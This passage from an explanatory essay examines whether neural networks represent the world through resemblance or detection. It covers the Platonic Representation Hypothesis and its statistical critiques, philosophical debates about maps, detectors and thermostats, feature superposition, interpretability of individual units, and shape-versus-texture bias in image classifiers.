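In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola went much further and proposed that networks trained with different aims, on different kinds of data, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, pictures and texts are the shadows, and the networks are supposedly recovering the world that casts them.

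Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each picture, a vision model's activations determine which ten other pictures are nearest to it, and a language model's activations determine which ten other captions are nearest to its caption. The score is the fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. They found that better language models had higher scores, even though these models had learned only from text. But the scores were low. In one typical pairing, the average was 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

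Huh and colleagues expected convergence because fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find a shared solution, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved a result for an idealised world, a series of events that pictures and words each record one-to-one. Any two events then have the same pointwise mutual information in both records, meaning that one event changes the probability of the other by the same factor. Some training methods make the similarity of two patterns approximate this quantity. With unlimited data and capacity, a picture network and a text network trained this way would therefore arrive at the same arrangement of patterns, though one might be rotated relative to the other.

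But real observations are not one-to-one, since many captions can fit the same picture and vice versa. Ramidi and Scharp add that much writing doesn't record observations. The proof therefore explains why networks might converge, but it doesn't show that actual networks will.

### The Aristotelian alternative and other tests

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that larger models can appear more alike for purely statistical reasons. Some similarity measures give positive scores even to unrelated networks, and the scores rise as layers become wider. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper models have more chances of a high score.

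To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. This gives a threshold that scores rarely exceed by chance. The corrected score is:

(observed score − threshold) / (maximum score − threshold)

If the observed score is below the threshold, the corrected score is zero. A score of 0.4 with a threshold of 0.3 and a maximum of 1 becomes about 0.14.

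Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities among all the items at once. The correlation between its scores and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after correction. For the measure of shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge on which items are near which others, but not on the distances between them or on the overall arrangement.

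This may concede too much, according to Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The CKA score expected by chance depends on how many directions a layer's patterns vary in, so searching for the best layer and then correcting for chance can subtract too much from larger models' scores. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correlation between size and similarity was 0.68 before the correction and −0.85 after it. When Shi and colleagues compared layers chosen in advance, at the middle or end of the models, the corrected trend kept its original direction. They conclude that whether models converge on an overall arrangement remains an open question.

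Shared neighbours are also weaker evidence than they seem. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the number of items from 1,024 to 15 million in *Back into Plato's Cave*, the overlap between models in each item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car, so it will be the same for a vision model and a language model. In a large collection, the nearest match may be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

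Shi and colleagues attribute this fall at least partly to scale, because the ten nearest items in a larger collection are closer together. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed stable. But scale alone doesn't explain why pairs of vision models, or pairs of language models, still had scores of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections. The result is good evidence that vision and language models share broad categories and organise the details within them differently. Richer captions reduced the gap, but only up to a length of 100 to 250 words.

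Koepke and colleagues also used 55 language models to test whether the original trend had continued. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, similarity to vision models levelled off among the more recent models. The trend partly continued when they used measures closer to the models' training, such as predicting text from Wikipedia.

The result also depends on which relation a researcher compares. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates structure from exact distance. Shi and colleagues report convergence in both local neighbourhoods and minimum spanning trees, which join all the items with the shortest possible total length of line. But they calculated that about 88% of the lines shared by a vision model and a language model joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees added little evidence of agreement on a larger scale.

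They also proved, for a simple mathematical model, that two networks with different training objectives can learn the same order of distances but different distances. Similarly, the two colour networks in the table above both place red closest to orange and furthest from blue, but in different proportions. Their contents match exactly if order determines content, but only approximately if proportions do. Churchland needs a reason to choose between order and proportions, and a measure of similarity doesn't provide one.

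### What agreement between networks can show

Models can agree for reasons other than the structure of the world. They often learn from overlapping material on the internet, and language models usually have similar designs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that, among language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with CKA scores of 0.864 and 0.612. It attributes the similarity that remains after training to shared design and shared statistics of language. The comparison shows that a high score doesn't require learning, but it doesn't fully support that explanation, because training could have removed the similarities found in untrained models and created new ones that depend on what the texts describe.

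Measured similarity also depends on the choice of test items. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that an activation pattern depends on both the model and the input, so the model alone is unlikely to explain the similarity. It describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but says there is no consensus on what the models are converging towards.

A 2025 experiment by Dominik Schnaus and colleagues, which Ramidi and Scharp describe, gives better support to Churchland. The researchers matched a vision model's categories to a language model's words using only the similarities within each model, without any labelled pairs. Their method classified 51.1% of pictures correctly on a set of ten categories, compared with 10% by chance. Structure alone was thus enough for a good part of the matching, as Churchland expected. Koepke and colleagues caution that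 such results come from restricted settings and don't extend to realistic collections. The researchers had also chosen ten categories and ten words that belonged together. Finding the best match between two such lists is much easier than determining, from structure alone, which things in the world either list is about.

Ramidi and Scharp accept that networks share structure but deny that this reveals the fundamental structure of reality. The word "dragon" has almost the same place in models of English and Portuguese, near the words for serpents and monsters, and pictures of dragons lie near pictures of the same creatures. But there are no dragons for this structure to match. Agreement about "hot" and "cold" doesn't show that these are objective properties either, since the same water can feel hot to one hand and cold to the other. These examples count against the claim that all shared structure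 describes fundamental reality, but not against the weaker claim that networks converge on a statistical model of whatever produces their data, including people who tell stories about dragons.

Even perfect agreement between networks' states would not settle what those states represent. Two copies of a map of the fictional land of Brobdingnag agree in every detail, but neither shows a real place. Likewise, if every network grouped whales with fish because its training data did, comparing the networks would not reveal the error. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, connect this with the disjunction problem, since a match between two networks' states doesn't determine whether those states mean "dog" or "dog or horse".

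Landau and Keren conclude that researchers need to identify which states carry content, how those states contribute to success or failure at a task, and what effects they have inside the network. A table of distances can't provide this information, because it includes every difference between two patterns, whether or not any later layer responds to it.

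## Detectors and maps: the return of resemblance, from 1996

While Churchland was applying structural correspondence to networks, other philosophers were reviving it as a general theory of content. Psychologists already knew the idea from Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an animal might carry a "small-scale model" of the world in its head and use it to try out actions before taking them. *Representations gone mental* (Morgan 2013) cites Craik's comparison of such a model to Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers. The machine works like the tides in the respects that matter for predicting them, though it looks nothing like the sea.

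### Cummins on error

Robert Cummins made an influential case for resemblance in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes* (1996). He distinguished a representation's content from its target, which is whatever the system applies it to on a particular occasion. Suppose a tourist in Lyon uses a map of Grenoble by mistake. The map's content is the layout of Grenoble, its target is Lyon, and the tourist gets lost because the two don't match.

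Cummins argued that theories based on causes or use can't distinguish content from target. If a state means whatever causes it, or whatever the system applies it to, then every apparent mistake helps determine what the state means, so it isn't a mistake. Counting only correct uses would require the theorist to know the content first, because a use is correct when the target fits the content. A theory based on resemblance avoids this problem, because the map corresponds to Grenoble however the tourist uses it. It also allows for large and small errors, since a map can match its target more or less closely.

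The argument works against simple causal theories, where it generalises the disjunction problem. It is less effective against functional theories, which can define correct uses as those favoured by natural selection, learning or training. Cummins's own theory also needs more than resemblance. As Newman's objection implies, one structure can match many things, and Morgan points out that a map of the New York subway might match the connections among some neurons in a reader's brain. Cummins therefore used a representation's function on a given occasion to determine its target. On his view, resemblance explains what the map shows, and function explains why it is wrong about Lyon rather than right about Grenoble.

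### Ramsey's job description challenge

In *Representation Reconsidered* (2007), William Ramsey argued that philosophers had neglected to ask whether an internal state does anything that makes it a representation at all, which they should settle before asking what it is about. Morgan illustrates this with a physiologist who says that kidneys use representations to filter blood. An account of the kidney's tubules and hormones would explain the filtering completely, so calling some of them representations would add nothing. By contrast, saying that a pump circulates the blood is informative, because part of the body does what pumps do (Gładziejewski, *Explaining Cognitive Phenomena with Internal Representations*, 2015).

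Ramsey called his demand the job description challenge. To meet it, a theory has to explain how a state can be about something, how it can be wrong, and how its content is relevant to its effects. The theory can't assume that someone inside the head interprets the state.

According to Ramsey, detectors fail the challenge. An infrared sensor turns on an automatic tap when hands come near, but it plays the same role as the handle on an ordinary tap. The body releases adrenaline in response to danger and antibodies in response to infection, yet few people would say either represents anything. Ramsey regarded such things as causal relays, which produce a useful effect when a certain condition holds.

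On Dretske's theory, a detector represents something only if it responds to that thing reliably and the system recruited it because of what it responds to. Ramsey replied with the example of someone who plants a tree so that its shadow will cool a certain spot at a certain time of day. The shadow depends on the sun's position and could serve as a sundial, but the gardener uses that dependence for shade and not for information. A useful dependence therefore isn't always a representation.

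Ramsey thought internal models do meet the challenge. One of his examples is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, which keeps the car on an S-shaped road. The groove stands in for the road, and this works because the two have the same shape, without anyone having to interpret the groove.

Ramsey thinks most neural-network theories describe only detectors, so if those theories succeed, they will explain thinking without representations, and people will have to revise their picture of themselves as having thoughts about the world. His critics replied that trained networks also contain structural correspondences, such as the distances between activation patterns that Churchland emphasised. Morgan expects Ramsey to answer that these relations are merely latent in the network. That would be reasonable if no later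 layer responded to them, but it wouldn't apply to a network whose outputs depended on them.

Morgan also argues that Ramsey's conclusion about detectors doesn't follow. The tree shows that exploiting a dependence isn't sufficient for representation, but a detector might still be a representation because of something else it does. Fruit flies have neurons that respond to temperature and help them avoid heat. Like the gardener, the flies use a dependence to stay cool, but the same neurons could also inform them about where the heat comes from.

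The dispute has since moved to the evidence from neuroscience. In a paper summarised by Sprevak and Fallon, John Krakauer and Ramsey criticise recent proposals for testing whether brain activity represents anything. They argue that researchers could explain and predict the same results by treating the activity as a causal mediator without content. They want a higher standard of evidence, which could depend on how later computations use the state. A network unit's correlation with dogs wouldn't meet this standard, since an automatic tap's sensor correlates with hands just as well.

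### Does similarity cause success?

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, proposed an experimental test of whether a system exploits the structural correspondence between a vehicle and its target. They used James Woodward's account of causation, on which X causes Y if intervening on X alone would change Y in some circumstances. If the system exploits the correspondence, increasing the degree of correspondence should improve the system's performance, and decreasing it should make performance worse.

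They expect this to hold only within limits. A map that included every detail of the terrain would be too complex to use. A statistical model that matched past observations too closely would predict new ones badly, because it would include chance patterns in the old data.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's main example is the place cells in the rat's hippocampus, whose tendencies to activate one another correspond to distances on the ground. As an illustration, they imagined an experiment in which a rat learns a maze and a researcher then changes these tendencies so that they match the maze less well. If the rat relies on the correspondence, it should get worse at finding food, in proportion to the distortion.

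One could object that because the experiment changes only the rat's brain, the brain's structure must be what matters, not its similarity to the maze. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski reply that the brain's structure determines what the rat does, but not whether it succeeds. Suppose, for example, that two routes lead to food, one 2 metres long and the other 5, and the rat always takes the one that is shorter on its internal map.

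| Internal map | Actual maze | Rat's choice | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|
| left shorter | left shorter | left | 2 metres |
| right shorter | left shorter | right | 5 metres |
| left shorter | right shorter | left | 5 metres |
| right shorter | right shorter | right | 2 metres |

Someone who knew only the map could predict which way the rat would turn, but not how far it would walk, because the rat takes the short route if and only if the map matches the maze.

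This is a good reply, but a table like this doesn't show that the rat uses a map. The same pattern would appear if the rat had a simple detector that was on when the left route was shorter and off when the right one was, because reversing the detector would make the rat walk further unless someone also reversed the maze. To find out whether relations matter, a researcher would have to leave each place cell firing at its usual spot and change only the connections between cells. If the rat still recognised places but planned worse routes, that would be evidence that it uses the correspondence between the connections and the distances.

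Not everyone accepts that brains contain structural representations. Gładziejewski's 2015 paper lists four conditions for a mechanism to count as representational. Its vehicle must correspond structurally to the target, guide action, be usable without a current causal link to the target, and allow the system to detect errors. In *Neural Representations Unobserved*, the philosopher Marco Facchin applies these conditions to single neurons, neural maps and activation spaces, and concludes that none of them meets the conditions.

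Facchin's version of the first condition requires a one-to-one mapping between parts of the vehicle and parts of the target, so a map fails if one dot stands for both Paris and Rome. A place cell that fired in two separate spots would fail for the same reason. But a coarse map may use one dot for a whole town and still be useful, so a definition that allows for limited resolution would accept some structures that Facchin's excludes.

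### The thermostat

Gerard O'Brien used one of Dretske's own examples to argue that resemblance explains what causal theorists use causation to explain. Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. When the room gets cold enough, the strip closes a circuit and turns on the furnace. Dretske held that the manufacturer uses the strip as a switch because its curvature indicates the temperature. O'Brien replied that the strip can work as a switch because its curvature mirrors the temperature.

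He supported this with two imaginary cases. If the strip's curvature matched the temperature without being controlled by it, the furnace would still come on at the right times. If the temperature affected the strip's warmth but not its shape, the furnace wouldn't. O'Brien concluded that the causal link matters only because it produces the correspondence.

The comparison isn't quite fair. The strip's shape controls the furnace, and in the second case the temperature no longer affects that shape, so O'Brien has removed the relevant causal link along with the correspondence. In the first case, something has to keep the strip's curvature matched to the room's temperature. A clockwork mechanism could bend the strip on a schedule that happened to match today's temperatures, but it would fail as soon as someone opened a window. The causal link explains why the match continues when conditions change.

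O'Brien's argument counts against theories on which the causal link itself explains what the thermostat does, but not against theories based on correlation, such as Shea's. Correlational theories already allow a state to represent something that doesn't cause it, as long as the correlation isn't an accident.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski think that even the thermostat's correspondence plays no part in how it works. They imagine changing the strip so that its shape at 33°C is closer to its shape at 17°C than to its shape at 34°C. They argue that the thermostat would still work, whatever the order of the shapes, as long as each shape occurred at the right temperature and set the furnace appropriately.

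To test both claims, suppose that the tip of the strip is at 1, 2, 3 or 4 millimetres when the room is at 17, 19, 21 or 23°C, and that the furnace runs whenever the tip is below 2.5 millimetres. It then runs at 17 and 19°C and stays off at 21 and 23°C. Of the 24 ways to assign the four positions to the four temperatures, four, including the original, make the furnace behave this way. Another of the four swaps the positions for 17 and 19°C and also those for 21 and 23°C, so the room is just as comfortable even though the positions no longer follow the order of the temperatures.

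The other 20 assignments make the furnace run when it shouldn't or stay off when the room needs heat. So O'Brien is right that the strip's shape has to fit the temperature in some way, and Gładziejewski and Miłkowski are right that the full order is unnecessary. The thermostat depends only on positions below 2.5 millimetres going with cold and the others with warmth, which is the correspondence that an on/off detector has.

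### Are detectors small maps?

Morgan compares two theories to argue that detectors are structural representations. According to the psychologist Randy Gallistel, a brain process represents something in the world if it has a structural correspondence to that thing, causal links sustain the correspondence, and the process guides behaviour towards the thing. Morgan thinks Dretske's theory is nearly the same, except that it doesn't require the correspondence, which every reliable detector has anyway.

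An on/off detector meets the exact definition of a structural correspondence. Its vehicles are the states "on" and "off", which represent the target's presence and absence. Let f assign presence to "on" and absence to "off". Let R be "has a higher activation than" and S be "contains more of the target than". R holds only between "on" and "off", and S holds only between presence and absence, in that order.

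A graded detector, such as a thermometer, preserves an order among many states. The number of ways to assign n states to n conditions is n! (n × (n − 1) × … × 1), and only one of them preserves a given strict order. The logarithm of this number measures how much the order rules out:

| States | Possible assignments | Bits needed to specify one |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 24 | 4.6 |
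| 10 | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |

An on/off detector's correspondence with its target rules out only one alternative, in which the detector is on when the target is absent. Someone who already knows that the detector comes on when a dog is present learns nothing more from being told that it resembles the presence and absence of dogs. The correspondence is more informative for a ten-state detector because it rules out more alternatives.

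Morgan regards this as a difference of degree. A car's oil light makes fewer distinctions than its fuel gauge, but both are measuring instruments. Nirshberg and Shapiro argue for the same conclusion with a spring scale that registers weight continuously. They imagine replacing the spring with one that moves in steps of 1 gram, then 2 grams, and so on, until it moves only once, at 100 kilograms. If the continuous scale is a structural representation and no single change of spring makes it stop being one, then the final on/off scale is one too.

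*Structural Representation is Analog Representation* (Maley, 2026) accepted this argument for some detectors but not others. Maley argues that structural representation is the same thing as analogue representation, in which one magnitude stands for another. The liquid in a thermometer rises with the temperature. It may move only in steps of 1°C, so that each height stands for a small range of temperatures, but whenever the liquid rises, the temperature has risen. A photograph works the same way in two dimensions, with darker and lighter points standing for different amounts of light. In each case the correspondence has to preserve the order of the magnitudes themselves, which excludes the made-up relations behind Newman's objection.

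Maley then compares two devices that stop a supermarket conveyor belt when an item reaches the end. One measures the distance to the item and stops the belt when the distance is short enough. A designer could refine its signal to show ten distances, or any other number. The other device shines a beam of light across the belt and stops the belt when an item interrupts the beam. Interruption has no degrees to represent, so Maley concludes that only the distance detector is a limiting case of a structural representation.

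The distinction is clear, but it depends on what each mechanism could have signalled. If both send the motor the same on/off signal, the motor can't respond to the difference between the mechanisms. The order of distances is then of no use to the belt, just as the order of positions within the cold range is of no use to the furnace.

It can also be hard to tell which kind of detector a network contains. Morgan describes a 1988 experiment in which Sidney Lehky and Terrence Sejnowski trained a network to work out the shapes of objects from shading. Some of its units responded to images much as the "edge" and "line" detectors in the visual cortex do. But when the researchers examined the role of these units in the network, they found that the units helped to extract the curvature of surfaces, which comes in degrees. The stimulus a unit responds to most strongly may therefore be a poor guide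 to its function in the network.

### Whether the difference is in the number of vehicles

Identifying detectors with maps doesn't necessarily help the defenders of representation. Facchin used it against them in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021), arguing that if maps and detectors work in the same way, and detectors aren't representations, then maps aren't either.

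Facchin's *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* later called this argument wrongheaded. A map is a single vehicle whose parts correspond to parts of the terrain. The possible heights of a thermometer's mercury correspond to possible temperatures, so no single height mirrors anything. An on/off detector can have a third kind of correspondence, over time. If the sensor on a garage door is on at noon, off for the next hour and on again at one, the sequence matches the times when something was in the doorway. Philosophers have called all three structural representations, and Facchin thinks this has kept them from settling their disagreements.

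Maley doubts that the number of vehicles matters so much. An array of thermometers spread over a region shows the temperature at every point, just as a weather map does. It would be odd to count one thermometer as many vehicles but a map made from hundreds of thermometers as only one vehicle.

But the example also supports Facchin's distinction, because the readings in the array exist at the same time. A device connected to them could find the warmest place or follow the temperature along a path. A single thermometer has only one height at a time, so nothing can compare its heights without a memory. Similarly, a layer in a simple image network produces its activation patterns for red and orange on different occasions, even if they are close together in activation space. A later layer can treat similar patterns alike, but it can compare two of them only if the network keeps both. Language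 models keep the patterns for different words in a passage, so they can compare them directly.

### Working without the target

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski also distinguish detectors from maps by what controls the system's behaviour. They describe two people crossing a city. One knows the route well, and landmarks control what he does as they come into view. He turns left at the church and right at the second crossing. The other has never been there and follows a satellite navigation device, whose stored map largely controls what he does. A map can also guide behaviour when its target is absent, as when someone plans a trip to a distant city. Place cells seem to do something similar, since their route-like sequences can occur while a rat is asleep.

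Morgan's main counterexample is the circadian clock, a biochemical mechanism that keeps a rhythm of about 24 hours in almost all animals and in plants. The clock matches the cycle of day and night, daylight keeps it in step, and organisms use it to time their behaviour. It therefore meets both Gallistel's conditions for a structural representation and Dretske's for a detector. But the clock produces the rhythm itself and daylight only adjusts it, so it isn't a simple detector. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski expect real systems to combine a model that runs by itself with detectors that correct it, and the clock fits that description well.

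A Somali cavefish shows what can happen without the correction. Its ancestors lived in darkness for millions of years, and its internal clock now has a period of 47 hours. The clock still regulates the fish's metabolism, but it no longer matches day and night or any other external condition it helps the fish deal with. A model may run for a while without a causal link to its target, but it usually needs one to keep matching the target.

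A causal link may also determine what a model is about. Ramsey suggested that a rat's internal map represents its surroundings, rather than an arrangement of stars with the same structure, because scientists posit the map to explain how the rat finds its way around. Morgan objected that rats' maps would then have had no definite content until scientists studied them. The better explanation is that the surroundings shaped the map and the rat uses it to move through them. Content fixed this way is underived, since it doesn't depend on anyone's interpretation, but it requires more than a correspondence between the map and the surroundings.

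### When the relations matter

If "resembling" means only having some structural correspondence, then anything that represents by reliable detection also resembles what it represents, because detection brings a correspondence with it. The claim that all representation involves resemblance would then be true of detectors but would explain nothing about them. The claim is more interesting if it means the system exploits relations among its states.

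The same metal strips can be used in both ways. An air vent that should open whenever it is cooler outside than inside could have one strip in each place and compare the positions of their tips. With the original positions of 1, 2, 3 and 4 millimetres for 17, 19, 21 and 23°C, the comparison is always right. The swap that left the furnace unaffected changes these positions to 2, 1, 4 and 3 millimetres. At 19°C inside and 17°C outside, the tips are then at 1 and 2 millimetres, so the vent stays closed when it should open. The comparison is now wrong for two of the six possible pairs of different temperatures.

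Each strip corresponds to temperature in the same way in the vent as in the thermostat, but only the vent depends on the full order of its positions. So the difference between a detector and a map depends partly on how the rest of the system uses the states, as well as on how many there are and how closely they mirror the world. The thermostat's strip can represent the cold because it closes the circuit when the room is cold, without any use of the relations among its positions. The vent's strips represent which place is warmer through a relation between them.

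An engineer could make the vent work with the scrambled strips by giving it a list of all the pairs and the right response to each. But the list would need 16 entries for four temperatures and 10,000 for a hundred, including pairs that might never have come up before. A vent that compares positions needs only one rule, which also works for new pairs. Similarly, a rat that uses the relations among its place cells could plan a route it has never taken. A correspondence gives this advantage only to a system that uses it.

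Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, propose a more demanding standard, on which a representational mechanism has to evaluate its information, for example by checking several sources against one another. Their example is software that reads typewritten pages. It exploits a correspondence between the shapes on the page and the letters of the alphabet, and when a letter is unreadable, it can use the rest of the word to identify it. A typewriter also responds to its user's choice of letters, but what the text says doesn't affect how it works, and it can't check the text. Mamak and Miłkowski argue that exploiting a network of correspondences lets a system respond to whether its information is accurate.

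This explains how a system could notice its own mistakes, which Gładziejewski's condition about detecting errors also requires. But a system can make a mistake without noticing it. A frog that snaps at a pellet goes hungry even if nothing in its brain compares the pellet with another source of information. If misrepresentation is supposed to explain such failures, requiring a system to detect its errors is too high a standard for representation in general, although it may be right for systems that correct themselves.

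## Image networks and robots: states linked directly to the world, from 2012

Light from a scene produces a photograph, which determines the activations of an image-classifying network. Few artificial systems have a more direct causal link to the world, so these networks are a good test of whether such a link can determine what an internal state represents.

Neural networks became the standard method in computer vision after 2012, when AlexNet, built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The right category was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the test photographs, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. After training, many units in its first layer responded to edges at particular angles or to patches of colour.

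In the same year, Quoc Le and colleagues trained a network on 10 million unlabeled images from YouTube videos. One of its units distinguished faces from other images with 81.7% accuracy. Always answering "no face" would have been right 64.8% of the time.

### What a unit detects

Researchers can investigate what a unit detects by collecting the pictures that activate it most, or by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the activation is high. *The physics of representation* (Poldrack, 2020) explains why similar work on brains gives ambiguous results. A landscape on a computer screen strongly activates the primary visual cortex, which could therefore be detecting computer screens, landscapes, complicated pictures or edges. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel narrowed the options by presenting lines of different widths and angles and recording how single neurons responded.

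The answer is less clear for the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds strongly to faces. Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues named it in 1997, but Isabel Gauthier and colleagues found in 1999 that it also responds to cars in car experts and to birds in birdwatchers. Since nearly everyone is an expert on faces, the region might instead detect whatever a person is expert at telling apart. Statistical models can distinguish between these possibilities but, as Poldrack notes, only those a researcher has thought to include.

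A correlation between a unit's activity and the presence of dogs in images is weak evidence that training made the unit a dog detector. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that common tools for interpreting networks can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard methods of analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a correction for the number of comparisons.

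Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, treat edge detectors in the visual cortex as a simple case of representation. The neurons carry information about edges, later areas use that information, and natural selection favoured the neurons for carrying it. The neurons can also be wrong, as in Kanizsa's illusion, where three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't drawn and some of these neurons respond to its missing edges. An artificial edge detector meets the same conditions if later layers use its activation and training preserved it for that reason.

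### Features as directions

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for a property of the input, such as a curve, and for the part of the network that detects it. The property is the content, and the part of the network is the vehicle.

The vehicle need not be a single unit. Suppose that dogs tend to raise the activations of two units together. The direction d = (0.71, 0.71) in activation space then corresponds to dogs, and the strength of the feature in a pattern h is:

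h · d = h₁d₁ + h₂d₂

Along the direction (0.71, 0.71), the pattern (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.99 and (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.14. A unit in the next layer with weights 0.71 and 0.71 computes this score, so later units can respond to a direction as easily as to one earlier unit.

A layer with 1,000 units can have at most 1,000 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can have vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The dot product of two random directions of length 1 is typically about 0.03 in size, so a feature on one hardly affects the reading of the other. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than they have units.

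Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, an AI company, demonstrated superposition in small networks in 2022. Three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.50, 0.87), c = (−0.50, −0.87)

When only a is present, the readings for the three features are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A function that changes negative numbers to zero then gives the right answer. If a and b occur together, the reading for each is only 0.5, and if all three occur, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together.

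### Are the directions arbitrary?

The word "dog" looks more like "dig" than like "wolf", but this doesn't affect its meaning. Superposed directions might be arbitrary in the same way. An engineer could swap the directions for dogs and trucks, adjust the weights of the later units that read them, and leave the network's outputs almost unchanged. Each direction would still have the minimal correspondence that any detector has with its target, but the relations between directions would play no part in what they represent. Such features would be the best candidates in any network for representation without resemblance.

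Some evidence suggests that the directions are less arbitrary than that. In Elhage and colleagues' small networks, features that often occurred together tended to have perpendicular directions, while features that rarely did could point in opposite directions. The arrangement reflected how often features occurred together rather than how alike they were.

In *Playing with Vision Embeddings*, Jensen (2026) examined DINOv3, a network that learned from images without any text. It turns each picture into 384 numbers, which define a direction, and training made these numbers similar for different crops of the same picture. Jensen added the direction for corn kernels to the one for a triumphal arch, then adjusted an image until its direction matched the sum. The resulting image showed an arch made of corn. Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, an interview with Dan Balsam of the interpretability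 company Goodfire, describes structure inside single features. The feature for a rabbit takes up a few dimensions, with the ears in one place and the face in another, and the pattern for a walking wolf moves as the wolf does.

If later layers use these relations, the features are partly maps, but these examples don't establish that they do.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the image network that researchers had studied most closely. He had helped to make one of its units famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, but he now thinks the unit detects V shapes. According to the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), foxes' pointed faces, flames and the spray from fireboats also activate the unit, while wheels and balls push its activation below zero.

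The essay also describes a test of how a layer copes with too few units. Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 units to 10 and retrained the network. The ten units covered broader features rather than combining unrelated ones. For example, a single unit for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. With improvements to the network's design, but no change to its size or training data, Cammarata found that 99–100% of the units in the last layer were easy to interpret, whereas researchers had originally found almost none that were.

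On this account, a unit that seems to detect "cat or car" detects a single property that the two share. That makes it less like a word, but a unit that detects V shapes, for example, is still a detector and not a map. The account is also hard to refute. Cammarata thinks units grow by branching, so that a unit for yellow flowers might extend to other yellow things, then to round things, and eventually to broccoli. Enough such steps could link almost any two things, so testing the claim requires experiments that follow units through training, which Cammarata has begun to do. Outside researchers were cautious. *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage, summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), quotes Chris Potts of Stanford University as calling the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind as finding it interesting but no great change to the overall picture.

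More systematic results exist for language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most units in one such model have a single dominant role, although some have several. An Anthropic study by Shone and Dunlap, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), examined both what activates each unit and what the unit adds to a model's output. A unit added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

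One of their units helped produce the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates the unit didn't mention John. Theories of content disagree about such a unit as they do about the frog. On Neander's theory, the unit's content depends on what it responds to, and on Millikan's, on what the later layers need from it.

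### Elephant skin on a cat

In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether image networks recognise objects by shape or by texture. They used software to combine the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They showed 1,280 of these images, from 16 categories, to people and to four networks. They ignored answers that matched neither the shape nor the texture, and counted how often the rest matched the shape.

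People chose the shape about 96% of the time, while ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose it 22% of the time. Later networks are much closer to people. In 2023, Google researchers reported that ViT-22B, a network with 22 billion weights, chose the shape 87% of the time, and that Imagen, an image generator they adapted to classify pictures, chose it 99% of the time.

| Who or what classified the images | Answers that matched the shape |
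|---|---|
| People | 96% |
| AlexNet (2012) | 43% |
| GoogLeNet (2014) | 31% |
| VGG-16 (2014) | 17% |
| ResNet-50 (2015) | 22% |
| ViT-22B (2023) | 87% |
| Imagen (2022, tested in 2023) | 99% |

Neither an elephant nor a cat was present, so "cat" seems a better answer than the older networks' "elephant" only because people take a picture's outline to show what it depicts. If the network's state meant "elephant skin", it was correct.

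Different layers can represent different things, which removes some of the puzzle. A unit in a middle layer may correctly detect wrinkled grey skin, but the output unit for elephants may be wrong because it relies on that unit. A doctor can similarly see spots correctly but wrongly diagnose measles.

The ordinary photographs used in training could not show whether the network was detecting an elephant's skin or its outline, because the two nearly always appeared together. Geirhos and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on pictures whose textures no longer matched their categories, and the share of its answers based on shape rose from 22% to 81%. With different feedback, the same design came to detect mainly shape instead of texture, as functional theories predict.

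A model may contain information about both shape and texture. Paul Gavrikov and colleagues found in 2024 that changing the wording of a question could move one vision-language model's share of shape answers from 49% to 72%. Since the wording changed how the model used its states, a low share of shape answers doesn't prove that a model fails to detect shapes.

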